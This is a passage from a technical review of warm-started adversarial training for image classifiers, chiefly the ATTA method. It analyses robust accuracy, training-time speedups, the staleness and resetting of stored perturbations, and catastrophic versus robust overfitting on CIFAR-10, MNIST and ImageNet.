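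On MNIST, however, the kind of noise mattered much more than the typical size of the perturbation. Wong and colleagues compared uniform noise at ε = 0.3 with an earlier scheme by Tramèr and colleagues, which starts each perturbation value at either +ε/2 or −ε/2. With a full step of size ε, the typical size is 0.82ε from uniform noise and 0.79ε from the earlier scheme. Average robust accuracy over ten seeds was 86.2% with uniform noise and 26.5% with the earlier scheme, whose results varied widely from seed to seed.

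Neither random noise nor free training reliably prevents the collapse. It can return at larger ε, and *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (Li, Jana and colleagues, 2020) found that it can also return in longer runs.

### Matched against unmatched starts

To test whether remembered solutions help, an experiment has to compare a perturbation from the same image with one from a different image. Jia and colleagues did this with FGSM training on CIFAR-10 over 110 epochs. They measured robust accuracy under AutoAttack for both the best and the last version of each network:

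| Starting point | Best version | Last version |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 37.07% | 0.00% |
| Previous batch (unmatched) | 43.30% | 42.08% |
| Same image's last epoch (matched) | 43.39% | 42.84% |

Matched starts led by only 0.1 points for the best version and 0.8 for the last. Jia and colleagues did not report how much results varied between runs, so these differences may be due to chance. Matched starts also need about 400 times as much storage as unmatched ones on CIFAR-10, which is hard to justify for such a small gain.

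Both warm starts did much better than random noise, which collapsed during the longer run. But unmatched starts did almost as well as matched ones, so the advantage probably did not come from reusing attacks specific to each image. Step size may explain some of it. Jia and colleagues describe a step of 1.25ε for the random-noise method, but their theory for the warm starts assumes a step no larger than ε, which would produce smaller perturbations.

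A matched start also can't help much when the attack takes a single large step, because that step can cancel a value at the wrong edge. With smaller steps, a good starting point can save much more work. Zheng and colleagues tested matched starts from the previous epoch with both PGD and single-step attacks.

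## Carrying perturbations from one epoch to the next

Zheng and colleagues' method, ATTA (Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples), keeps one perturbation for each training image. Each time the image comes up again, the program loads its perturbation, improves it with one or more attack steps on the current weights, trains on the perturbed image and stores the perturbation for the next epoch. ATTA-k takes k steps each time, so ATTA-1 takes as many attack steps as FGSM training, and ATTA-10 takes as many as PGD-10.

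### How much of an attack survives an epoch

An adversarial example transfers if it fools a network other than the one the attacker used to make it. ATTA relies on transfer between successive versions of the same network, so Zheng and colleagues measured that transfer first. Examples made against the networks of the three preceding epochs kept more than 93% of their effect on the current network, while examples made against separately trained networks kept less.

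In experiments by Mądry and colleagues, a PGD-7 attack lowered accuracy by only 62% as much when computed on a second adversarially trained copy instead of on the network itself. The two experiments used different networks and measures, so the gap between 93% and 62% is only a rough guide. But separately trained networks start from different random weights, while networks from neighbouring epochs share all but the last few hundred or thousand updates. In the linear classifier discussed earlier, a stored perturbation keeps 93% of its strength if 3.5% of the weights have changed sign.

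If a perturbation loses little strength in an epoch, a single new step may add more strength than the perturbation lost, so the attack gets stronger from epoch to epoch. Zheng and colleagues tested this by taking one step per epoch and carrying the perturbation into the next epoch. The accumulated perturbations were as strong as a fresh PGD-12 attack after 10 epochs on CIFAR-10, and as strong as a fresh PGD-35 attack after 40 epochs on MNIST.

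Ten old steps could match twelve new ones because the two additional steps probably add little. A PGD attack gains less and less from each extra step, and with steps of 2/255, four are enough to go from zero to the edge of the allowed range. The MNIST result is a harder test, because ε is 0.3 and Mądry and colleagues used steps of 0.01, so reaching the edge takes thirty steps.

If the weights and crops stayed the same, one step per epoch for ten epochs would be the same computation as a ten-step attack. Huang, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size*, make a similar point by treating all the stored perturbations as one long list of numbers. Each training step updates the current batch's part of the list to increase the loss, then updates the weights to reduce it, so both optimizations continue throughout training. A cold start erases the list, so the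 attack has to start over each time training returns to an example. Their convergence analysis assumes that the loss is convex in the weights and concave in the input. Neither holds for deep networks, so the analysis motivates the method but does not guarantee convergence.

### The algorithm

Write Δ for the stored perturbation of a padded training image x, and T for the random crop and flip that the program chooses at a particular visit. ATTA then runs as follows:

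```
1  for each training image:  Δ = 0, or random values between −ε and ε
2  for each epoch:
3      for each padded image x with label y:
4          choose a random crop and flip, T
5          δ = T(Δ)
6          repeat k times:
7              δ = clip( δ + α · sign( ∇δ L(θ, T(x) + δ, y) ), −ε, ε )
8          θ = θ − η · ∇θ L(θ, T(x) + δ, y)
9          undo T on δ and write the result into Δ
```

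Lines 6 to 8 are ordinary PGD training. A cold start would replace line 5 with initialization to zeros or noise and omit line 9. The first epoch is always a cold start because there is no earlier attack to load. Zheng and colleagues also clear the stored perturbations every few epochs, for reasons related to staleness.

The clipping in line 7 has to be relative to the clean image. A program that saves the whole adversarial image, as ATTA does, could easily clip around that saved image instead, because the attack starts there. The perturbation could then grow by up to ε each epoch, and after ten epochs a colour value could be 80 levels from the original instead of at most 8.

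Huang and colleagues ran ATTA-1 on CIFAR-10 with a step of 4/255, half the usual ε. If raising one colour value always raises the loss, a single step from a cold start at zero perturbs that value by +4/255 in every epoch. With a warm start, the perturbation reaches +4/255 in the first epoch and +8/255 in the second, then stays at that limit. The main attraction of ATTA-1 is that perturbations can reach full size even though the steps are small.

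A warm start does worse at first when the network changes and the best direction for that colour value reverses. The stored value is at +8, and the attack moves it to +4, 0, −4 and −8 over the next four visits. A cold start would give −4 each time, so the warm start is worse for two visits, equal at the third and better from the fourth. Whether it helps overall depends on how often the best direction reverses, and a 93% transfer rate suggests that reversals are rare for most of the values that matter.

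Loading, transforming and saving the perturbations takes little time if they fit in the graphics card's memory. Huang and colleagues kept them there and trained for 30 epochs on CIFAR-10. On a small network (ResNet-18), ATTA-1 took 0.30 hours and FGSM from random noise took 0.22, so the extra work may have added about ten seconds per epoch. On a much larger network (WideResNet-28-10), the times were 1.70 and 1.67 hours, a difference of 2%.

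### Keeping the perturbation aligned with the image

Standard CIFAR-10 training changes each image slightly every epoch. It pads the image to 40 × 40, cuts out a random 32 × 32 crop, and mirrors the crop half the time. The crop can start at nine positions in each direction, so each image has 9 × 9 × 2 = 162 versions.

If a program stored the perturbation unchanged and added it to the next crop, the two would line up only once in 162 visits on average. The perturbation would be off by an average of about three pixels both horizontally and vertically, and half of the time it would also be mirrored relative to the image. A change meant for the edge of an aeroplane's wing would land on the sky beside it, where it may do nothing or even help the network.

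ATTA avoids this by storing the perturbation in the coordinates of the padded image. Line 5 gives the perturbation the same crop and flip as the image, and line 9 reverses them, which Zheng and colleagues call inverse data augmentation. They also trained ATTA-1 on CIFAR-10 without the inverse transformation:

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Robust accuracy under PGD-20 |
|---|---|
| PGD-1 | 22.3% |
| ATTA-1 without the inverse transformation | 42.55% |
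| ATTA-1 with the inverse transformation | 50.96% |

Alignment added 8.4 percentage points. But the misaligned version was 20 points better than PGD-1, so about 70% of ATTA-1's advantage over PGD-1 did not depend on putting the perturbation in the right place. Some of that 70% may come from the size of the perturbation, since a small step from a leftover perturbation gives a larger perturbation than a small step from zero. The rest may come from differences between the training runs, which the timings below show.

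Alignment mattered more for ATTA-1 than in the FGSM experiments of Jia and colleagues, where aligned starting perturbations did barely better than unaligned ones. The step size could explain the difference. A full FGSM step can cancel a wrong value in the starting perturbation in one epoch, but ATTA-1's smaller steps need two, and by then the crop has changed twice.

One limitation of the inverse transformation is that each visit updates only the part of the stored perturbation inside the crop. A pixel in the corner of the original image is inside the crop for only 25 of the 81 possible positions, or 31% of visits, while the central 24 × 24 pixels of the padded image are updated on every visit. The stored values near the edges are therefore older on average.

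Some changes to an image cannot be reversed exactly. Cropping and flipping only move pixels, so the program can put each value back where it came from. Rotating or rescaling blends neighbouring pixels, and reversing that blurs the perturbation. A program that rotates or rescales images will therefore start its attacks in the next epoch from weaker perturbations than the ones it found.

### Robust accuracy with one step per visit

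The results for single-step attacks are the most striking in the paper. With one attack step per visit, Zheng and colleagues compared cold and warm starts on two datasets:

| Dataset | PGD-1 (cold start) | ATTA-1 (warm start) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 22.3% | 50.96% |
| MNIST | 15.82% | 96.31% |

On CIFAR-10, ATTA-1 even beat PGD-10, which reached 47.1%, by 3.9 points. The largest gain claimed on CIFAR-10 is 7.2 points, so that figure presumably belongs to a version of ATTA with more steps.

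In Zhang and colleagues' MNIST experiments, robust accuracy after training from a cold start depended heavily on the length of the attack. Under PGD-40, networks trained with PGD-5 reached 42.4% robust accuracy, those trained with PGD-10 reached 77.0%, and those trained with PGD-40 reached 96.6%. ATTA-1's 96.31% is therefore about what one would expect from training with a full-length attack. This agrees with the earlier measurement, in which forty accumulated steps on MNIST were as strong as a fresh PGD-35.

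But PGD-1 is a poor baseline for single-step methods. One small step from a cold start can't reach most of the allowed range, so the network trains on perturbations much weaker than those it will face. With one larger step from random noise, Wong and colleagues reached 46.06% on CIFAR-10, under a stricter test, and 86.2% on MNIST.

Compared with these figures, ATTA-1's lead falls from 29 points to about 5 on CIFAR-10, and from 80 points to about 10 on MNIST. These comparisons are rough because the networks and training schedules differed. Most of the gap between PGD-1 and ATTA-1 seems to come from the length of the cold-start step, and a practitioner could close much of it without storing anything.

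### Where the speed-up comes from

Zheng and colleagues claim that ATTA needs 12 to 14 times less training time than earlier methods on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with comparable robustness. For plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10, PGD-10 took 2,027 minutes and ATTA-1 about 135, a slightly larger speedup of roughly 15 times. As the count of passes showed, going from ten steps to one can make training at most 5.5 times faster, so something else must also have sped up ATTA.

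Comparing runs with the same number of steps helps to separate the causes:

| Steps per visit | Cold start | ATTA | Cold start ÷ ATTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten | 2,027 minutes | 690 minutes | 2.9 |
| One | 435 minutes | about 135 minutes | 3.2 |
| Ten ÷ one | 4.7 | 5.1 | |

Taking one attack step instead of ten makes training about five times as fast, whether the attack starts from scratch or from a stored perturbation. The remaining factor of about three appears even when both methods take the same number of steps. Reusing attacks can't explain this part of the speedup within an epoch, because a stored perturbation doesn't make an attack step faster and takes extra time to load.

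The most likely explanation is that ATTA trained for fewer epochs. Zheng and colleagues used a 40-epoch schedule for ATTA on CIFAR-10, and the example in their published code evaluates the network saved after epoch 38. They took the schedule from Zhang and colleagues, who had designed it for YOPO. Zhang and colleagues trained their own PGD baselines for 105 epochs, which they described as common practice. If the PGD baselines for ATTA also ran for 105 epochs, the difference in epochs would account for a factor of 2.6, and the remaining difference of about 10% to 20% could easily come from differences in the code.

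On that assumption, PGD-10 would take about 770 minutes for 40 epochs, and ATTA-1 would be 5.7 times as fast instead of 15. That speedup is close to what one would expect from the pass count for any single-step method, with or without a warm start.

As with YOPO, part of the extra factor could be a real benefit if the method makes the network learn in fewer epochs, but showing that would require a PGD-10 run on the same 40-epoch schedule. The short schedule isn't specific to warm starts, since YOPO used it while starting each visit with a new perturbation.

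On MNIST, the shorter attack is enough on its own to explain a twelvefold speed-up. PGD-40 spent 3,723 seconds on its attacks, or about 93 seconds for each of the forty steps, and 210 seconds on the weight updates. With one step instead of forty, the same run would take 303 seconds, which is 13 times as fast.

On MNIST, ATTA-40 was slower than PGD-40, which takes the same number of steps. This is expected if the two ran for about the same number of epochs, because ATTA-40 does all the work of PGD-40 and also loads and saves its perturbations. A warm start saves time only when it is used to reduce the number of steps. The possible saving is larger on MNIST than on CIFAR-10 because the usual MNIST attack takes more steps.

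### Later tests with AutoAttack

The main robust accuracies for ATTA on CIFAR-10 come from PGD-20, and the published code provides PGD tests for MNIST and CIFAR-10. PGD is closely related to the attack that ATTA trains on, so a network could resist both and still be vulnerable to other attacks. AutoAttack also includes a gradient-free attack, so it is less likely to overestimate robustness.

Huang and colleagues later retrained ATTA-1 and tested it with AutoAttack. They were developing a variant with a different step size for each image, which Teymourian and colleagues describe as inspired by ATTA, and used the original method as a baseline. Their results include FGSM from random noise and ordinary PGD-10 training:

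| Dataset and network | ε | FGSM from random noise | ATTA-1 | PGD-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 8/255 | 42.95% | 42.51% | 45.97% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 8/255 | 0.00% | 46.84% | 51.27% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 16/255 | 0.00% | 19.11% | 27.24% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 8/255 | 19.73% | 21.03% | 23.04% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 8/255 | 0.00% | 24.42% | 27.11% |
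| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 2/255 | 43.58% | 45.00% | not run |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 4/255 | 0.00% | 29.46% | not run |

CIFAR-100 is a similar collection to CIFAR-10 with a hundred classes. The zeros in the third column are cases of catastrophic overfitting.

ATTA-1 is robust in these tests, but it no longer does better than PGD-10. On CIFAR-10 with the larger network and ε = 8/255, it is 4.4 points behind. PGD-10 also leads by 4.6 points under PGD-50 (53.53% against 48.94%), so the change of attack isn't why ATTA-1 falls behind.

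The difference seems to lie in the PGD-10 baseline. In the original experiments, ATTA-1 reached 50.96% under PGD-20, only 2 points more than in the later ones under the stricter PGD-50. PGD-10 training rose from 47.1% to 53.53% despite the stricter test. Huang and colleagues had shortened the training schedules. Their single-step runs on CIFAR-10 lasted 30 epochs, and PGD-10 took five times as long as ATTA-1 on the larger network, about what would be expected if both ran for the same number of epochs. Long training can cause robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy falls on test images while it keeps rising on training images. The original baseline may therefore have been both slower and less robust because it trained for too long, although differences in network and learning rate could also have contributed.

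With more comparable schedules, ATTA-1 cuts training time by a factor of five and lowers robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by three or four points at the usual ε. The gap grows with the size of the allowed perturbations. At ε = 16/255, ATTA-1 is 8.1 points behind PGD-10 on the larger network. In the same setting, changing the test from PGD-10 to AutoAttack lowers robust accuracy by 11.0 points for ATTA-1 and 8.7 for the PGD-trained network, so weaker tests overstate ATTA-1's robustness a little more.

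The main advantage of ATTA-1 over FGSM from random noise is that it did not collapse in any of the runs in the table. Where FGSM did not collapse either, the two differed by less than two points, and FGSM was slightly ahead on CIFAR-10. FGSM also used a larger step of 1.25ε, which is 10/255 at the usual ε and 20/255 at ε = 16/255, while the step for ATTA-1 was set to 4/255. A shorter step from random noise might also have avoided the collapse, although its perturbations would have been smaller. These results can't separate the effect of the stored perturbations from that of the shorter step.

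On ImageNet, reading perturbations from disk slowed training too much, so Huang and colleagues kept them all in memory at a lower resolution. They shrank each perturbation from 224 × 224 to 32 × 32 pixels before storing it and enlarged it again the next time they used the image. At four bytes per value, this reduces the memory needed from 770 GB to about 16 GB. Each stored number represents a patch of 7 × 7 pixels, which works only if the best perturbation is similar across neighbouring pixels. Where it alternates in sign within a patch, the values largely cancel and the attack starts close to zero there.

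With ResNet-50 and ε = 2/255, ATTA-1 reached 45.00% accuracy under AutoAttack after 111.7 hours of training on two graphics cards. FGSM from random noise reached 43.58% in 115.0 hours, and free training reached 40.80% in 108.3 hours. These times are too close to rank the methods by speed, since the FGSM run at ε = 4/255 took 103.6 hours for the same number of epochs. Huang and colleagues lacked the compute for PGD-10 training on ImageNet, so it is unclear how much more robust the longer attack would have made the model.

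It is also unclear how much the stored perturbations contributed on ImageNet. Huang and colleagues list a step of 4/255 for ATTA-1 in their baseline settings and give no separate value for ImageNet. If they also used that step with ε = 2/255, a single step would be as large as the full allowed range of a colour value, so every value would end at an edge of its range wherever it started. The stored perturbation would then affect only the point at which the program measured the gradient. A run with the same step size and a random start would show whether starting from the stored perturbation made any difference.

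## Deciding when to discard a stored perturbation

Zheng and colleagues clear their stored perturbations because starting an attack from an old perturbation can be worse than starting from none. Whether it is worse depends on how far the worst-case perturbation has moved since the last visit and how far the attack can travel in one visit. For a loss with a single peak, a short calculation shows when the old perturbation is the worse starting point.

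### How closely a warm start follows a moving peak

Suppose the loss is strongly concave in the perturbation, meaning it curves downwards in every direction by at least some fixed amount. Then there is exactly one best perturbation. If the curvature also has an upper limit, a gradient step of suitable size multiplies the distance to it by at most ρ, a constant below 1. Hadiji, Sachs and Guzmán (2024) show in *Tracking solutions of time-varying variational inequalities* that this still holds when each step ends by moving back to the nearest allowed point, as long as the allowed set is closed and convex. The box of allowed perturbations meets both conditions.

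Let the attack take k steps per visit, and let the best perturbation move by at most c between epochs. If the attack finished epoch t at distance e(t) from the best perturbation, it starts the next visit at most e(t) + c away, so:

```
e(t+1)  ≤  ρ^k · ( e(t) + c )
```

Over many epochs, this bound settles at the value where both sides are equal. A cold start that begins at distance R from the best perturbation has a simpler bound:

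```
warm start:   ρ^k · c / (1 − ρ^k)
cold start:   ρ^k · R
```

The warm start has the smaller bound when c is less than (1 − ρ^k)·R, which is the distance that k steps cover from a cold start if each step shrinks the distance by exactly ρ. In other words, a warm start is better if the best perturbation moves less in an epoch than a cold attack travels in one visit. With ρ = 0.8 and R = 1, the bounds are:

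| Movement per epoch (c) | Steps per visit (k) | Warm start | Cold start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.06 | 0.11 |

When the peak moves slowly, one step from the stored perturbation (a warm start) gets about as close to it as four steps from a fresh one (a cold start), which end at a distance of 0.41 from the peak. When the peak moves quickly, as may happen early in training, a one-step attack does worse from a warm start than from a cold one. With ten steps the warm start is better, but both attacks end so close to the peak that the choice hardly matters.

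The threat model rules out the worst-case figure of 2.0. If R is the distance from the centre of the box to a corner, no two allowed perturbations are more than 2 apart, so one step leaves a distance of at most 1.6. The bound also assumes that the peak keeps moving in the same direction. If it alternates between two points 0.5 apart, the warm-start distance settles at 0.22. But for a steady drift, the formula is exact for some losses. Hadiji and colleagues proved a similar bound on the sum of squared distances, measured before each update. They also used a family of quadratic problems to show that no substantially better bound holds for every method of this kind.

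A value of 0.8 for ρ may be optimistic. In *Understanding the Curse of Unrolling*, Mehmood, Knoll and Ochs (2026) ran gradient descent on random least-squares problems with 50 data points. With the best fixed step size, ρ was about 0.76 for two unknowns, 0.974 for ten and 0.9997 for forty. At ρ = 0.974, a single cold step covers 2.6% of the distance to the peak. A warm start then has the smaller bound only if the peak moves less than 2.6% of R per epoch.

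PGD does not fit this model exactly, because it uses only the sign of the gradient. Each step changes a colour value by α, regardless of how far the value still has to move, so it is more informative to count the steps needed to correct a wrong value.

### A stale perturbation with two features

Suppose a linear classifier scores an input by w·x, the input x = (1, 0.2) has label +1, and ε = 0.3. The margin equals the score, so a lower margin means a stronger attack. With weights (2, 0.5), the clean margin is 2.1, and the worst perturbation, (−0.3, −0.3), lowers it to 1.35.

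Training then changes the weights to (2, −0.5). The clean margin is now 1.9, and the worst perturbation, (−0.3, +0.3), lowers it by 0.75 to 1.15. The stored perturbation still lowers the margin by 0.6 through the first feature but raises it by 0.15 through the second, so the margin falls by 0.45 to 1.45. That is 60% of the reduction from the worst perturbation.

From the warm start, one further step of 0.3 only cancels the second value, which had the wrong sign, moving it from −0.3 to zero, while clipping holds the first at −0.3. The margin falls to 1.30. A fresh FGSM attack takes a step of the same size from zero and reaches the true worst case, a margin of 1.15.

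With steps of 0.1, the comparison depends on how many the attack takes:

| Steps of 0.1 | Margin from a cold start at zero | Margin from the stored perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.90 | 1.45 |
| 1 | 1.65 | 1.40 |
| 2 | 1.40 | 1.35 |
| 3 | 1.15 | 1.30 |
| 6 | 1.15 | 1.15 |

The stored perturbation is ahead of the cold start for the first two steps because it is already correct on the feature with the larger weight. It falls behind at the third step, when the cold start reaches the worst case, and catches up only at the sixth. So the loss before the attack begins is a poor test of staleness. At that point the stored perturbation has a much higher loss than the clean input, even though a three-step attack does better from a cold start. A fair test compares the two attacks after their last step.

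### How long a wrong value lasts

Zheng and colleagues used different step sizes for different versions of ATTA. The table shows how many visits a colour value needs to reach the edge of its range from zero, and to cross from one edge to the other, if the gradient always has the same sign:

| Method | ε | Step size | From zero to an edge | From edge to edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATTA-1, CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.015 | 3 visits | 5 visits |
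| ATTA-2, CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.01 | 2 visits | 4 visits |
| ATTA-3, CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.01 | 2 visits | 3 visits |
| ATTA-10, CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.007 | 1 visit | 1 visit |
| ATTA-2, ImageNet | 2/255 | 1/255 | 1 visit | 2 visits |
| ATTA-1, MNIST | 0.3 | 0.01 | 30 visits | 60 visits |

ATTA-10 can correct any stored value within one epoch, so staleness should matter little to it. ATTA-1 takes five epochs to do so, and for the first three it does worse than a cold start with the same step. If the loss is linear in that value, the warm start makes up for this after about six epochs, so it is better than a cold start for values whose best direction lasts longer than that.

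On CIFAR-10, ATTA replaces every stored perturbation with small random noise once every ten epochs. Ten epochs is long enough for a wrong value to cross the range and stay at the correct edge for a while. However, each reset leaves the model training on half-strength perturbations for about one epoch, because the next attack can move each value by only 0.015, about half of ε. The second attack after the reset brings the values close to the edge.

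On MNIST, Zheng and colleagues never reset the stored perturbations. With steps of 0.01, ten epochs of ATTA-1 would have moved each value only a third of the way to the edge of the allowed range. Their 60-epoch run was just long enough to move a value from one edge to the other.

The tracking model gives a reason to doubt that regular resets help. If c stays constant, the warm-start bound moves steadily from its cold-start value towards its long-run value. When the long-run value is lower, each reset undoes the improvement in the bound. For example, with c = 0.1 and one step per visit, resetting every ten epochs raises the average bound from 0.40 to 0.58. When the long-run value is higher, a cold start at every visit is better than a reset at every tenth.

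A reset helps if the peak moves quickly at first and then slows down. Suppose the fast phase leaves an attack 1.6 from the peak, and c then falls to 0.1. The warm start needs five epochs to reduce the bound to 0.8, while a cold start reaches 0.8 immediately. This favours one reset when the network settles down, but regular resets are a reasonable precaution if the practitioner does not know when that will happen.

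### When the loss has more than one peak

The loss of a deep network is not concave in the perturbation, so an attack can end at a local maximum that is not the highest. Suppose an attack can change one colour value by −8 to +8 levels, and the loss is 2.0 at −8 and 1.8 at +8, with a valley in between. The attack finds −8 and stores it. Training on that perturbation then lowers the loss at −8 to 1.2 but leaves the loss at +8 unchanged. As long as the gradient at −8 still points outwards, the warm-started attack stays there, and the network never trains on the stronger perturbation. A random start would find +8 about half the time if the valley is near the middle.

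More steps do not solve this problem, because they only bring the attack closer to the top of the same peak. Smaller changes between epochs do not solve it either. Hadiji and colleagues suggest that their tracking results might extend to some harder problems if each new solution stays within the region from which the method would have reached the previous one. For an attack, meeting this condition would only ensure that it keeps following the peak it started on.

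A warm start also removes the variation that Mądry and colleagues got by using a new random start each time training returned to an example. Their experiment with 100,000 random starts is reassuring because it found local maxima with similar loss values, but the networks they attacked had been trained with random starts. Training that repeatedly lowers the loss at the same maximum could leave it high at others.

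Zheng and colleagues looked for strong perturbations that warm starts had missed. Under PGD-20, the robust accuracy of ATTA-1 on CIFAR-10 fell from 50.96% to 49.56% with a larger attack step, and to 48.48% with 20 random starts. The larger drop, about 2.5 points, does not suggest that many had been missed. They reported no equivalent test for a network trained from cold starts, so it is unclear whether any of the drop comes from reuse.

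Research on bilevel optimisation has compared warm and cold starts more generally. In a bilevel problem, such as adversarial training, the objective of an outer problem depends on the solution to an inner one. Vicol, Lorraine and colleagues (2022), in *On Implicit Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization*, distinguish three ways to solve the inner problem after each outer update. A cold start begins from the same initial point each time and runs until it converges. A full warm start begins from the previous solution and runs until it converges. A partial warm start also begins from the previous solution but takes only a few steps, as ATTA does.

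If the inner problem is strongly convex (or strongly concave, for an attack that maximises), a cold start and a full warm start are equivalent because there is only one solution. Otherwise they can lead to very different results. Vicol and colleagues condensed MNIST into a single synthetic image, with the image as the outer variable and a classifier's weights as the inner one. The warm-started classifier reached 90.8% accuracy on the original data, compared with 30.7% from cold starts. But a classifier retrained from scratch on the final synthetic image reached only 12.9%. The warm-started weights had retained information from all the earlier versions of the image.

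The distillation experiment applies to stored perturbations only by analogy. Its inner variables are network weights, which can fit one image in many ways, and its inner and outer problems have different objectives. In adversarial training, the inner variable is a perturbation inside a small box, and both problems use the same loss, so two equally strong perturbations are equally bad for the current network. Their gradients with respect to the weights can still differ, and Latorre and colleagues used this to construct their counterexample. It is therefore plausible that a warm-started run depends on which peaks its attacks found early, but the distillation experiment does not show how large that effect is.

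### Rules for resets, steps and fresh starts

Most of the following rules are inferences from the arithmetic above. Zheng and colleagues reset the perturbations every ten epochs and did not vary this interval in their ablation experiments, which removed or replaced one part of ATTA at a time. Their results show that ATTA works with this interval but don't establish whether it needs resets at all.

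The reset period should be several times longer than the number of visits to an example that an attack needs to grow from zero to the edge of the allowed range. ATTA-1 needs three visits on CIFAR-10, so a ten-epoch period is near the lower end of what makes sense. This rule is inferred, as is the advice not to reset near the end of training. ATTA's published pseudocode resets whenever the epoch number is a multiple of ten. In a 40-epoch run, that includes the final epoch, so the last weight updates would use half-strength perturbations.

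The step size α matters through k·α, the farthest a colour value can move in one visit. If k·α is at least 2ε, the attack can correct any value in one visit and has little need for resets. If it is much smaller than ε, perturbations build up slowly and mistakes last for many epochs. A single step of about ε/2 is a compromise that Zheng and colleagues used successfully, but they did not compare it with other step sizes for ATTA-1.

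A program can also keep the perturbation and temporarily enlarge the step. *Adversarial examples attack based on random warm restart mechanism* (2021) divides an attack into cycles, each starting from the previous cycle's adversarial example. The step size is reset to a large value at the start of each cycle and then shrinks, which is meant to help the attack escape poor local maxima. The method is designed for attacking a fixed network, so using it between training epochs is an extrapolation.

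Learning-rate changes are a natural guide to timing, because smaller weight updates should move the peak less. It makes sense to use cold starts while the weights are changing fastest, reset once when the learning rate first drops, and keep the perturbations after that. No experiment described here tests this whole schedule, but some evidence supports its parts. Gupta and colleagues could leave out early attacks altogether without harm, as long as attacks began before the learning rate fell. Li and colleagues also assumed that a weak attack is enough early on. They trained with FGSM for 70 epochs, at half the usual ε in one version, and then used PGD for fewer than ten. If early attacks can be weak, cold starts do little harm in that phase. ATTA's third reset falls just before its first learning-rate cut, which comes after epoch 30, though this may be a coincidence. With a cyclic learning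 rate, the equivalent time to reset would be some time after the learning rate peaks.

Giving each image a 10% chance of a fresh random start at every visit can replace resets. Each image then restarts about once every ten epochs, but no epoch consists entirely of half-strength perturbations. Szegedy and colleagues also replaced a random part of their pool of adversarial examples, and some methods that store attack prompts for language models do something similar. Noise drawn from the whole allowed range should reach more peaks than the small noise that ATTA uses. The 10% figure is a guess based on ATTA's reset period and hasn't been tested for warm-started image attacks.

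Attacking a fixed target is one way to slow staleness, and it has direct experimental support. In TRADES, the attack normally tries to move the network's output away from its output on the clean image, which changes as the network trains. Zheng and colleagues instead attacked the correct label, which stays fixed. With ATTA-1 on CIFAR-10, this raised robust accuracy under PGD-20 from 52.08% to 54.50%. Earlier work on TRADES had found that the moving target worked better with cold starts, which suggests that the fixed label helps specifically because the attack reuses old perturbations.

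Keeping more history than the last perturbation is riskier. Jia and colleagues tried a version that accumulates each image's gradients over all earlier epochs as momentum. Momentum usually speeds up optimisation on a fixed problem, but Dall'Anese, Simonetto and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization and Learning with Information Streams*, found that the fastest methods for a fixed problem can be the worst at following a changing one. The heavy-ball method, a standard form of momentum, can diverge on a simple least-squares problem that changes over time. Predicting how the solution will move is more promising in theory. Simonetto, Mokhtari and colleagues (2015), in *A Class of Prediction-Correction Methods for Time-Varying Convex Optimization*, estimate the next solution and then correct the estimate with gradient steps. With this prediction, halving the time between updates cuts the long-run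 error bound to a quarter instead of a half. But the prediction inverts a matrix of second derivatives, which for a single CIFAR-10 image would have 3,072 rows and columns.

A practitioner can also measure staleness. Once per epoch, the program runs the usual k-step attack twice on one batch with the same weights, first from the stored perturbations and then from fresh starts. If the fresh attack reaches a higher average loss, the stored perturbations are no longer worth keeping. With 391 batches per epoch on CIFAR-10, the second attack adds about 0.3% to the attack steps. This rule is also inferred, and it can discard perturbations too early when the step size is small, because a warm start that reaches a lower loss than a fresh start now may reach a higher one three epochs later.

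## Recognising when a model has overfitted to its training attack

Comparing stored perturbations with fresh ones shows whether the training attack is still as strong as it should be, but not whether the network resists other attacks. A network can classify most FGSM images correctly and still fail on every PGD image, while the training loss seems normal throughout. This risk is highest with attacks that take little compute. Warm starts are mainly a way to make those attacks usable, so a practitioner who reuses perturbations needs to test for this kind of overfitting during training.

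### Sudden and gradual overfitting

Catastrophic overfitting usually happens within an epoch. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a network on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at ε = 8/255, PGD accuracy on test images fell from 40.1% to 0.0% around epoch 23, while FGSM accuracy rose from 43.5% to 86.7%.

Robust overfitting takes much longer to develop. Rice, Wong and Kolter drew attention to it in *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2020), and it affects PGD training too. Wei, Guo and Wang trained a CIFAR-10 network for 200 epochs in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025). Robust accuracy on test images peaked at 47.8% around epoch 108 and fell to 42.5% by the end of training, while robust accuracy on the training images kept rising.

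| | Catastrophic overfitting | Robust overfitting |
|---|---|---|
| Usual speed | One epoch | Tens of epochs |
| Fall in PGD accuracy on test images | To about zero | A few points |
| PGD accuracy on training images | Falls to about zero | Keeps rising |
| Test accuracy under the training attack | Jumps | Falls slowly |
| Cause | The attack stops finding strong perturbations | The network fits its training images too closely |

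PGD accuracy on training images is the clearest way to tell them apart, because how quickly accuracy falls can be misleading. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2021) trained a network with one step of DeepFool, an attack that estimates the distance to the decision boundary and moves just past it. The network's PGD accuracy began to fall at epoch 36 and reached zero only around epoch 65.

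Preventing the sudden collapse does not prevent the network from losing robustness with longer training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion avoided the collapse for up to 200 epochs with a method called GradAlign, but training for more than 30 epochs still made the network slightly less robust on test images.

A larger ε makes catastrophic overfitting more likely. In one set of 30-epoch runs on CIFAR-10, FGSM worked up to ε = 6/255 from a zero start and up to 9/255 from random noise. Free training and PGD-2 also collapsed, at larger values of ε. Robust overfitting does not rise steadily with ε. Wei and colleagues found little of it at 2/255, a loss of 5.3 points at 8/255 and 3.2 points at 16/255.

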